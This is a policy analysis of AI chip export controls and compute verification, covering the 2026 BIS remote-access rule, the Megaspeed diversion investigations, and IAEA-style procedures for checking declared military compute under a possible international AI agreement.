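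The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

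For H100s, the threshold works out as

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per chip ≈ 760 chips.

That is 0.76% of the example cluster. It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP per year that each recipient would have been allowed under the 2025 low-volume exception, which the new rule abolishes. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold "notably low".

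The 760-chip threshold applies to one data center or to a group of "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites whose physical or digital networks let them work as a single pool of computing. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing one cluster among several connected buildings. The threshold applies separately to each site that works independently.

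At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would perform about 9.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, roughly 2% of the estimate for training Grok 4. A customer that rented that many at each of 50 sites could perform nearly as many operations in a year as that training run used. It would struggle to combine the sites for a single training run, but could run existing models at all of them without much trouble. The threshold therefore hinders training large models more than using them, although BIS wants to restrict both.

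The threshold is also based on computing speed rather than the amount of computing over time. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for a day gets 240,000 chip-hours and is far above the threshold. One that rents 700 for a year gets 6.1 million chip-hours and is below it. Using speed makes some sense if the worry is one large training run, but much less if it is the total amount of computing.

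The law firms describe the counting slightly differently. WilmerHale says the total covers the access that all companies within the rule's scope receive at a data center, whereas Katten refers to computing provided to "a" company. Ten unrelated Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold if counted together but fall far below it if counted separately. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could clarify which count applies.

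### When the customers change later

A data center that has no Chinese customers when its chips arrive may have many of them a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the owner, operator or other responsible party to get a license when this happens. Legally, the change of use counts as a transfer of the chips within the country, even if nobody moves them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies even to an operator that took no part in the original export.

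Exporters that ship without a license must warn the recipient about this duty, according to The National Law Review (2026). Data centers that were above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

This is a sensible answer to a weakness of the older approach, in which officials decided at the time of sale, but it will be hard to enforce. BIS may not know when an operator takes on a new customer, and the chips look the same from outside. Enforcement will depend heavily on whether operators report changes that could lose them their largest customers.

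The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress hasn't passed the bill. A court might accept BIS's control over future chip shipments but reject its claim to regulate a foreign company that only rents out chips it already owns.

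### Recommender systems

A data center may provide any amount of computing to a Chinese company without a license under this rule if the chips run only a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses the next video in an app. The definition, which Holland & Knight quotes, requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. WilmerHale adds that a system for generating new content does not qualify.

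The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and Katten lists the customer, the TPP and the checks on the customer among the details required. (Katten also warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, because it tells operators serving recommender systems that they can continue for 90 days but then need a license.)

Under this exemption, declared use matters again. If a Chinese video company rents 20,000 H100s, 26 times the threshold, whether it needs a license depends on what it says it uses them for. The same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The word "exclusively" makes the night job a clear violation, but someone still has to detect it.

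Electricity use might help distinguish a training run from serving videos, since only the demand for videos varies with the viewers' time of day. But the company could also be training its recommender at night, which the exemption seems to allow.

### If the data center won't name its customers

Exporters are expected to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know that the chips are going to a prohibited use. Katten and The National Law Review both describe this as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before it ships, so the exporter can rebut the presumption.

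Suppose that the example cluster is in Norway and its operator won't say who used the unexplained 30%, or 30,000 chips for a full year. The rule would stop the operator's supplier from sending more chips without a license unless the operator provided the missing information. It would not assign any number of chips to China. Even a small amount of suspected Chinese use could be enough, because Chinese customers would reach the threshold with only about one in forty of the unexplained chips.

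This presumption is easier on honest operators than one that counts the whole excess as military. An operator with idle chips can still name all its customers, because idle hours have none. A company with a secret commercial project would have to reveal who owns it, but not necessarily what it is training. Ownership records also usually exist already, unlike proof of past use.

A dishonest customer can also rent computing capacity through a front company whose owners appear to live in Singapore or London. The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight explain that it applies if a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The exporter is then supposed to know whom its customer's customers serve, which is difficult for a server manufacturer.

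### Nationality in place of military use

BIS justifies the rule by the danger that advanced models could support "military- and intelligence-related activities". To apply it, however, officials don't have to decide whether any particular job is military. They need the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing. The difference shows up if the example cluster in Norway has these customers:

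| Customer and work | Remote-access rule | Cap on military compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese retailer training a shopping assistant on 1,000 H100s | License needed | Not counted |
| Chinese video company running recommendations on 20,000 | Exempt if the supplier reports it | Not counted |
| French company designing missiles on 20,000 | No license needed under this rule | Counted, if the test covers the workload |
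| Singaporean company training a model for a Chinese bank on 5,000 | License needed | Not counted |

The rule is simple because it avoids most of the questions a cap would raise. Nobody has to decide whether a weather model that helps a navy is military, how much computing a civilian economy needs, or what to do with idle hours. The location of a company's headquarters is usually public and rarely changes. The rule also doesn't require inspecting the customer's code, which is the kind of inspection states resist most.

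This rule relies on nationality, which is a poor measure of military use. Strider and SCSP found military, defense or sanctions ties at about 10% of the organizations behind China's AI data centers. Even if they missed many, most Chinese customers probably want the chips for ordinary business. An American or French weapons program, however, can rent unlimited computing power. That is acceptable for an export control, whose purpose is to restrict a rival. It would not work in a treaty, because China would be very unlikely to agree to count all its companies' computing as military while the United States counted none.

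The headquarters test determines who must apply for a license, but officials still have to decide case by case who should get one. That review may also bring back the questions the test avoids. An official who receives the Chinese retailer's application has to decide whether the shopping assistant is a threat, and will presumably want to know what else the chips could do and who owns the retailer.

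The rules also depend on where the chips are located and who owns them. A Chinese company seeking 10,000 H200s for a data center in China can get a case-by-case review under the January rule. If it wants to own the same chips in Norway, BIS applies a presumption of denial. If it rents them from a Norwegian company, the supplier needs a license, which BIS again reviews case by case. These differences reflect how the rules developed more than how useful the chips would be to China's army.

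### Documented diversion

Customers can also smuggle the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 is far above what investigators have documented shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, which would be about 450 chips at $30,000 each.

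C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Although the number of chips is tiny, the buyers are known, so these purchases are better evidence of possible military use than a much larger shipment to an unknown buyer would be. Even so, a university with defense ties may have bought a few chips to teach students.

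Criminal cases involve larger amounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, prosecutors in Singapore have charged a company director over the purchase of 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the total was about 7,300 chips. According to Epoch AI, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through an intermediary that sent the servers on to China. Courts have yet to test these accusations.

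### Megaspeed's chips and buildings

The most closely watched case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. It rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, which was generally legal at the time. It was unclear whether all the chips it bought were still in its data centers.

Tom's Hardware reports that American officials noticed that the number of chips Megaspeed had imported did not match the capacity of the data centers it had disclosed. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed's Malaysian sites held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported from Nvidia.

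The most detailed public numbers are secondhand. Crypto News Navigator cites customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia showing imports of 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. That is about $34,000 per chip, so the two figures are consistent. More than half of the chips (over 68,000) were from the newer Blackwell generation, but Nvidia's staff reportedly saw only a few thousand of these when they visited. Most had arrived more than six months earlier, so recent delivery can't explain the whole difference.

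At about 1,000 watts each, 136,000 chips would need 136 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. A complete comparison would set this against the power and space available to Megaspeed at every site, but no such list is public. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026) reports that a data center company in Malaysia reassigned 68.4 megawatts, previously reserved for Megaspeed, to another cloud provider. That could have powered at most about 68,000 such chips. If Megaspeed had bought chips for that space, some might be in a warehouse.

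Nvidia disputes that anything is missing. It said that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times and that all the chips were there, according to Thairath Online, which adds that Bloomberg had found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Several others have also checked the company or are doing so now:

| Who checked | When | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Several visits | Nvidia says all chips were on site; a secondhand account says its staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells |
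| BIS | June 2025 | It verified a shipment, but Megaspeed hasn't disclosed what BIS examined |
| Malaysia's trade ministry | In the second half of 2025, according to Megaspeed | The ministry says Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary "has never been cleared" |
| Indonesian police | Early 2026 | They found server racks but no chips, according to an unnamed official |
| A law firm hired by Megaspeed | Announced in November 2026 | It is to count all the company's chips; no total is public |

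The BIS visit shows how narrow an end-use check can be. Singapore's home affairs ministry called it a shipment verification, according to The Daily Jagran's *Indonesian Police Raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request* (2026). Confirming that the chips on one invoice have arrived doesn't show that chips from 200 other shipments are still there. The Business Times asked the Malaysian ministry which sites it had visited and what it found, but got no answer before publication. Without dates, sites and serial numbers, outsiders can't tell whether these checks contradict the customs records or covered something else.

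The empty server racks that police found at the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary are suspicious only if Megaspeed had declared that the chips were there. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) reports that the racks seemed never to have been unpacked. An official said investigators believed that much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet. But the office is on the fifth floor of an office building, where nobody would expect to find thousands of working AI chips, and Megaspeed also rents space in an industrial estate outside Jakarta.

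Malaysia opened its own investigation on November 13, 2026, three days after its trade minister had said there was none. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that the subsidiary, Speedmatrix, needed no permit to bring chips into Malaysia. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send advanced American AI chips out of the country. Speedmatrix reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025. Any chips that left before July 2025 would not have needed that permit, although exporting them could still have broken American law. Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that any of the chips left.

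No authority has publicly found that Megaspeed broke American export rules. If investigators find all 136,000 chips in its data centers, that will remove the grounds for suspecting smuggling, but it won't show what the customers did with the chips.

### Malaysia's disclosure duty

It would be easier to compare chips with buildings if governments routinely collected figures on both. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers in the country will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

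Suppose a company reports that it has imported 50,000 chips for one site. At 1,000 watts each, they need 50 megawatts at full load, or roughly 30 to 40 megawatts at the usual average of 60 to 80% of full load. If the site reports an average of 10 megawatts, most of the chips are probably idle, still in boxes or somewhere else. An inspector could then count the chips at the site. A reading of 35 megawatts would be reassuring but not conclusive, because older servers could be using the power.

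Speedmatrix is a tenant in other companies' data centers, so a meter for the whole building would combine its consumption with its neighbors'. Malaysia would need a separate reading for each tenant, the model of each chip, and a record of chips that leave.

The November rule gives American officials a second source of data on chip imports. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, but exporters must report these shipments to BIS monthly, giving the product, quantity, TPP and destination. If the American and Malaysian governments shared their records, a company that declared 40,000 chips to Malaysia when exporters had reported 50,000 would have to explain the difference.

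Such a comparison would probably have raised questions about Megaspeed much earlier.

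## From an unexplained excess to a finding

When several organizations checked Megaspeed's chips, nobody had specified in advance what evidence would settle the matter. An agreement on military compute would have to specify this, because its members will probably find mismatches every year. Proposals for verifying AI agreements don't always cover this step. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at the detection of a violation and leave the response to others.

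### A procedure for the example cluster

Suppose that an agreement caps the example cluster's military use at 20% and ignores 10 percentage points of excess as normal idle time. The operator declared 10% military use and left 30% unexplained, so it has to answer for 20 points, or 175.2 million chip-hours. The procedure might look like this (the deadlines are only suggestions):

1. An inspectorate sends the operator's government a question that gives the size of the excess and its margin of error. If the declared hours could be off by 5%, the whole excess is between 232 and 293 million chip-hours.
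2. The government has 10 days to reply and 30 days to produce evidence.
3. The evidence has to include something the operator doesn't control alone, such as meter readings from the utility, customers' own accounts or records that the operator sealed at the time.
4. If the evidence is missing or inadequate after 30 days, the 20 points provisionally count as military. The cluster's military share rises to 30%, which is above the cap, but nobody has yet accused the operator of cheating.
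5. Inspectors visit the site, compare the hardware and job records with the reply, and interview staff.
6. After 90 days, a deciding body accepts the explanation, finds a violation, or states that it can't tell and keeps the provisional count.

The operator only has to explain part of the excess. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips do, lets verifiers check it, and shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. In the example, the operator has to explain 10 of the 20 points. The other 10 would fit under the cap even if they were all military, so the operator could keep secret a commercial project of up to 87.6 million chip-hours.

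The faster a violation does harm, the shorter the deadlines must be. In 30 days, 30,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours, or 2.5% of the example cluster's annual capacity. A month's delay therefore matters little under an annual cap, but it could matter a great deal under a limit on training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. At 40% utilization, those 30,000 chips could reach that limit in about 23 hours.

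The draft therefore sets short deadlines. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to clarify the matter, half the maximum under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the agreement's council calls for a challenge inspection (a visit to a site that a member suspects), the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Even this process would be too slow to stop a training run at the example cluster, so the draft relies mainly on continuous monitoring.

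### Who decides

Under the draft, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so each country could veto an inspection of its own data centers. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's own council vote against it within 12 hours.

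The draft has two partial remedies for a deadlock. The technical staff must give everything they receive to both governments, which also run their own verification efforts. A member with "credible evidence" of a prohibited project may also act without the council, first through sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging or attacking the data center. A dispute between the two main members could therefore end in an attack without any agreed finding.

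Dividing the work would probably be safer. Technical staff could calculate the excess, send the question and apply the provisional count under fixed rules, without a vote. Governments would decide only whether to find a violation, and the accused government couldn't vote on its own case. Great powers may refuse to join on those terms, which is presumably why the draft gives them a veto.

### How much proof each step needs

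A false alarm and a missed violation have different costs, and both costs change from one step to the next. Let q be the probability that a cluster hides military work, A the cost of acting against an innocent operator, and B the cost of not acting against a guilty one. Acting costs (1 − q) × A on average and not acting costs q × B, so acting is worthwhile when

q > A ÷ (A + B).

A mistaken question costs an honest operator some staff time. A mistaken provisional count could leave a hospital group unable to rent chips, and a mistaken inspection could expose a valuable model. A mistaken finding could bring sanctions or drive a country out of the agreement. Missing a real violation lets an army keep computing power it promised to give up, and neighbors who suspect as much may start cheating too. With invented cost ratios, the required probabilities are:

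| Step | Cost of missing a violation, compared with a false alarm | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 49 times | 2% |
| Demand evidence and count the excess provisionally | 9 times | 10% |
| Enter the site | 3 times | 25% |
| Find a violation | One ninth | 90% |

In the invented figures used earlier, a cluster without a large excess has a 1.3% chance of hiding military work, so nobody would ask about it. A large excess raises the chance to 17%, which is enough to demand evidence. If the electricity meter then shows that supposedly idle chips were running, the chance rises to 39% and inspectors can enter. If the operator also can't name a customer, the chance rises to 88%, still just short of the threshold for a finding.

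People who disagree about the danger will want different thresholds. If superintelligence could kill everyone, as the draft holds, then B is almost unlimited and even a small probability justifies action. But the draft also allows military strikes, possibly against a nuclear power, which makes A enormous too. The phrase "credible evidence" doesn't settle how to weigh A against B.

### How the IAEA judges a state's declarations

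The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a similar problem every year. It has to judge whether a state's declaration is correct (the declared nuclear material is still in peaceful use) and complete (there is no other nuclear material).

Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct mainly through accounting. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state divides its facilities into areas and records the nuclear material that enters, leaves and remains in each. The agency makes its own measurements and states how much material is unaccounted for in each area, with the limits of accuracy for that amount. A compute inspectorate could report excess capacity in the same form.

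Accounting can't reveal a plant that nobody declared, so judging completeness takes other evidence. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams of information that the agency compares roughly once a year:

- what the state reports about itself
- what inspectors and their instruments find
- other information, such as news, scientific papers, the agency's databases and what other states volunteer.

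A false declaration then has to agree with evidence that the state may not control. For 2024, the results for the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements were as follows, according to the IAEA and a table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency:

| Conclusion | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 92 |
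| No conclusion | 15 |

All 75 states in the top row have an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. For the 92 states, the agency found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material, but it couldn't draw the broader conclusion that nothing was undeclared. The other 15 still use an outdated agreement for states with little nuclear material, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw a conclusion for them, partly because the old text limits its verification work.

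Most of these states are therefore neither fully cleared nor accused. An AI inspectorate would need the same middle category for a country whose declared clusters look fine but which may have undeclared ones.

Under the standard agreement, the IAEA also doesn't have to prove that a state is making a bomb. The agreement's aim is to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) defines diversion more narrowly, as using material for a purpose that the agreement prohibits. But under paragraph 19, the agency's Board of Governors can report a state if the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion to weapons. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. A state can take most disputes about the agreement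 to arbitration, but not this finding.

This wording would suit an unexplained excess because inspectors could truthfully report that they can't rule out military use of 175.2 million chip-hours, but could rarely prove that the army used them. But almost any cluster with incomplete records would meet this standard. Paragraph 19 allows the Board to act but doesn't require it to, and a compute agreement would need similar discretion or a minimum size for the excess.

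An AI inspectorate would also need to treat similar cases the same way. The IAEA (2014) promised to use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. If the inspectorate questioned every 30% excess in China but ignored the same excess in Virginia, it would soon lose China's cooperation.

Iran shows how slow the process can be. In two resolutions in 2024, the IAEA's Board called it "essential and urgent" that Iran resolve questions about its nuclear material. It also asked for a full assessment of possible undeclared material by the spring of 2025, which the agency provided in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A finding can justify pressure on a state, but it doesn't produce the missing evidence. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025, and its resolution that November (IAEA, 2025) still referred to "long outstanding safeguards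 issues".

### Adapting state evaluations to AI

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in these evaluations. She judged how hard each would be to build, which institutions it would need, who would support it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database that collects open-source information twice a day, which analysts then check | Public database of model releases, company announcements, patents and chip shipments | High feasibility |
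| Voluntary reports beyond what a state owes | Developers publish more about compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemized list of all nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment at a data center | Low |

The open-source database rates well because researchers could build it without permission from a government or company. The hardware list rates poorly because it needs an authority that can compel operators to report, and no such authority exists. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, but they suggest that the list, which would help most with an accurate count of capacity, is also the hardest of the three to get.

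Comparing the streams would still be useful before such an authority exists, for example by checking a developer's voluntary chip count against shipping records. To evaluate military share, the inspection stream would also need to include workload checks.

### Who has inspected whom

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari wrote after a two-day research event in April 2026, reports on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It distinguishes inspections by the other party from inspections by an organization, either one the treaty created or one that already existed.

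In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Institutions provided the inspectors in 4.9%, compared with 47.4% in treaties with more members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two states can manage mutual visits, but hundreds of such arrangements would be hard to coordinate. They add that a neutral organization's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of national inspectors.

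All ten clauses that forbid interfering with satellites and other national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty should protect such monitoring too, which would be new.

These figures show which mechanisms negotiators chose but don't measure how well those mechanisms worked. Even among multilateral treaties, fewer than half used institutional inspectors, so the record supports using them less firmly than the tenfold difference suggests.

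Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization instead of an expanded IAEA. The organization would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports, patterns in cloud use and data that operators volunteer. Its inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities, and would visit other sites when the data showed an anomaly or a member asked. Inspectors could be difficult to recruit because IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

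The most original proposal from Andersson Sundén and colleagues is an automatic trigger. Under existing treaties, a state has to accuse another before a challenge inspection can take place, and they say this doesn't happen when a great power protects the violator. With an automatic trigger, an anomaly in the compute data would start the process without an accuser.

A trigger would spare small states a diplomatic fight, but if it started inspections automatically, it would cause too many false alarms. In the earlier invented figures, most of the 230 clusters with a large excess were innocent, and the superintelligence draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year. A trigger that sends a question would take far less effort, and the replies could show which 20 sites most deserve a visit. However, operators would learn the trigger level and keep their excess just below it.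 Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work.

### How the draft agreement treats clusters and armies

The draft covers any "chip cluster" with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if a network lets them work together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be covered. The example cluster is 6,250 times the limit.

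The paper sets the limit at 16 chips so that a banned training run would be very slow. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The paper acknowledges that so low a limit will be hard to enforce, since even clusters of 100 chips may be difficult to find.

Within 120 days, governments would have to move all covered clusters into declared facilities and register their chips, and they would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would stay on site and use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and declarations of the work the chips do. They could have some declared jobs rerun to check that the results match. The technical body could also restrict the connections between chips so that a cluster can run existing models but not train large ones.

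If these methods can't give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices have to confirm that they stay off. This is a much harsher response to an unexplained excess than counting it as military, and it makes attribution unnecessary.

Military clusters aren't exempt, but the technical body may rely more on automated checks at sensitive sites, give foreign inspectors less physical access and tighten security around their visits. According to the draft, armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI, and unequal treatment could look unfair. The draft doesn't specify the minimum access inspectors need. An army that admitted no inspectors would in principle have to turn off its cluster, and other states would then need some way to confirm that it had.

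### Four answers for closed military sites

One answer is to keep AI clusters away from sensitive bases, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises. The superintelligence draft cites a precedent from START, which barred long-range missiles from space-launch sites. Separation works for a civilian cluster that might otherwise share a base with a missile unit. It doesn't help much with an army's own clusters, because the army will want to keep its most secret work on its own bases.

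Inspectors could instead enter only agreed areas. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. On a base, the host could cover other equipment along the inspectors' route. But random selection protects against cheating only inside the agreed area. If the army keeps another 10,000 chips in the next building, inspectors cannot select them.

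Inspectors have long monitored sites by checking only what enters and leaves. For 13 years under the 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they couldn't go inside the factories.

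Gate monitoring suits a military cap well because, if everything on the base counts as military, inspectors need to know how many chips are there but not what they do. However, a server with eight chips fits into a car, so inspectors would have to search far more vehicles than at Votkinsk. They would also need a count of the chips already inside. Cameras at the data hall's doors might be less intrusive than searches at the main gate, and Baker and colleagues note that data centers already use security cameras. The power line offers a rough check on the number of chips. At the ratios of the Indiana and Memphis sites, 10 megawatts of computing equipment can support about 8,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents, although newer chips would raise that number.

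The last answer is a fixed allowance that nobody inspects. The IAEA's standard agreement similarly lets a state exempt small quantities on request, up to one kilogram of plutonium and other special fissionable material in total, and ten tonnes of natural uranium. A kilogram of plutonium is well below the eight kilograms that the agency treats as enough for a bomb, but an army would want a computing allowance large enough to be far more useful. With 50,000 H100-equivalents, it could perform 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year at 40% utilization, more than Grok 4's training is estimated to have used. Other states would also struggle to check that it had only 50,000, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips worldwide to remain untraced.

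| Answer | What other states can check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clusters away from bases | Civilian clusters, with normal access | The army's own clusters |
| Agreed areas | Chips and monitoring equipment in those areas | Anything elsewhere on the base |
| Entrances only | Chips going in and out, and total power | Chips already there, small deliveries and all use |
| Fixed allowance | Nothing inside the allowance | Use, and any chips above the allowance |

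A cap on military compute would probably work best if states kept civilian clusters off bases, monitored the entrances of large military clusters and counted those clusters in full. A small allowance could cover the rest. Counting chips isn't enough to verify a limit on training runs, so states would also need at least some access to agreed areas.

### Paragraph 14

The closest legal precedent for exempting military computing from inspection is paragraph 14 of the standard nuclear safeguards agreement. It lets a state without nuclear weapons take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the state hasn't promised to avoid. The usual example is fuel for submarine reactors.

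The state must tell the IAEA about the activity, confirm that it breaks no promise of purely peaceful use, and commit not to make explosives with the material. The two sides then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

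The weakness is that the agency has to take the promise about explosives on trust. Its consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The paragraph sets no maximum quantity or fixed time limit. A state could therefore lawfully remove a large amount of highly enriched uranium for submarines, and inspectors couldn't check in the meantime whether some of it was going into a bomb.

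A compute agreement could copy the accounting and add the missing limits. The example operator might register the serial numbers of 10,000 chips, withdraw them from monitoring for a year and accept that their full capacity counts as military use. That capacity is 87.6 million chip-hours, the same as the operator's declared military use. Inspectors would check the serial numbers when the chips returned to monitoring, and the operator would still have to explain any excess on the other 90,000 chips.

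Inspectors can measure how much of the uranium comes back, but they could not tell from returned chips how the chips had been used. This matters little under a cap, because the full capacity of the withdrawn chips has already been counted against it. If the agreement also banned particular military work, such as training a model above a certain size, the army could do that work on the withdrawn chips, and inspectors would have to rely on its promise that it hadn't.
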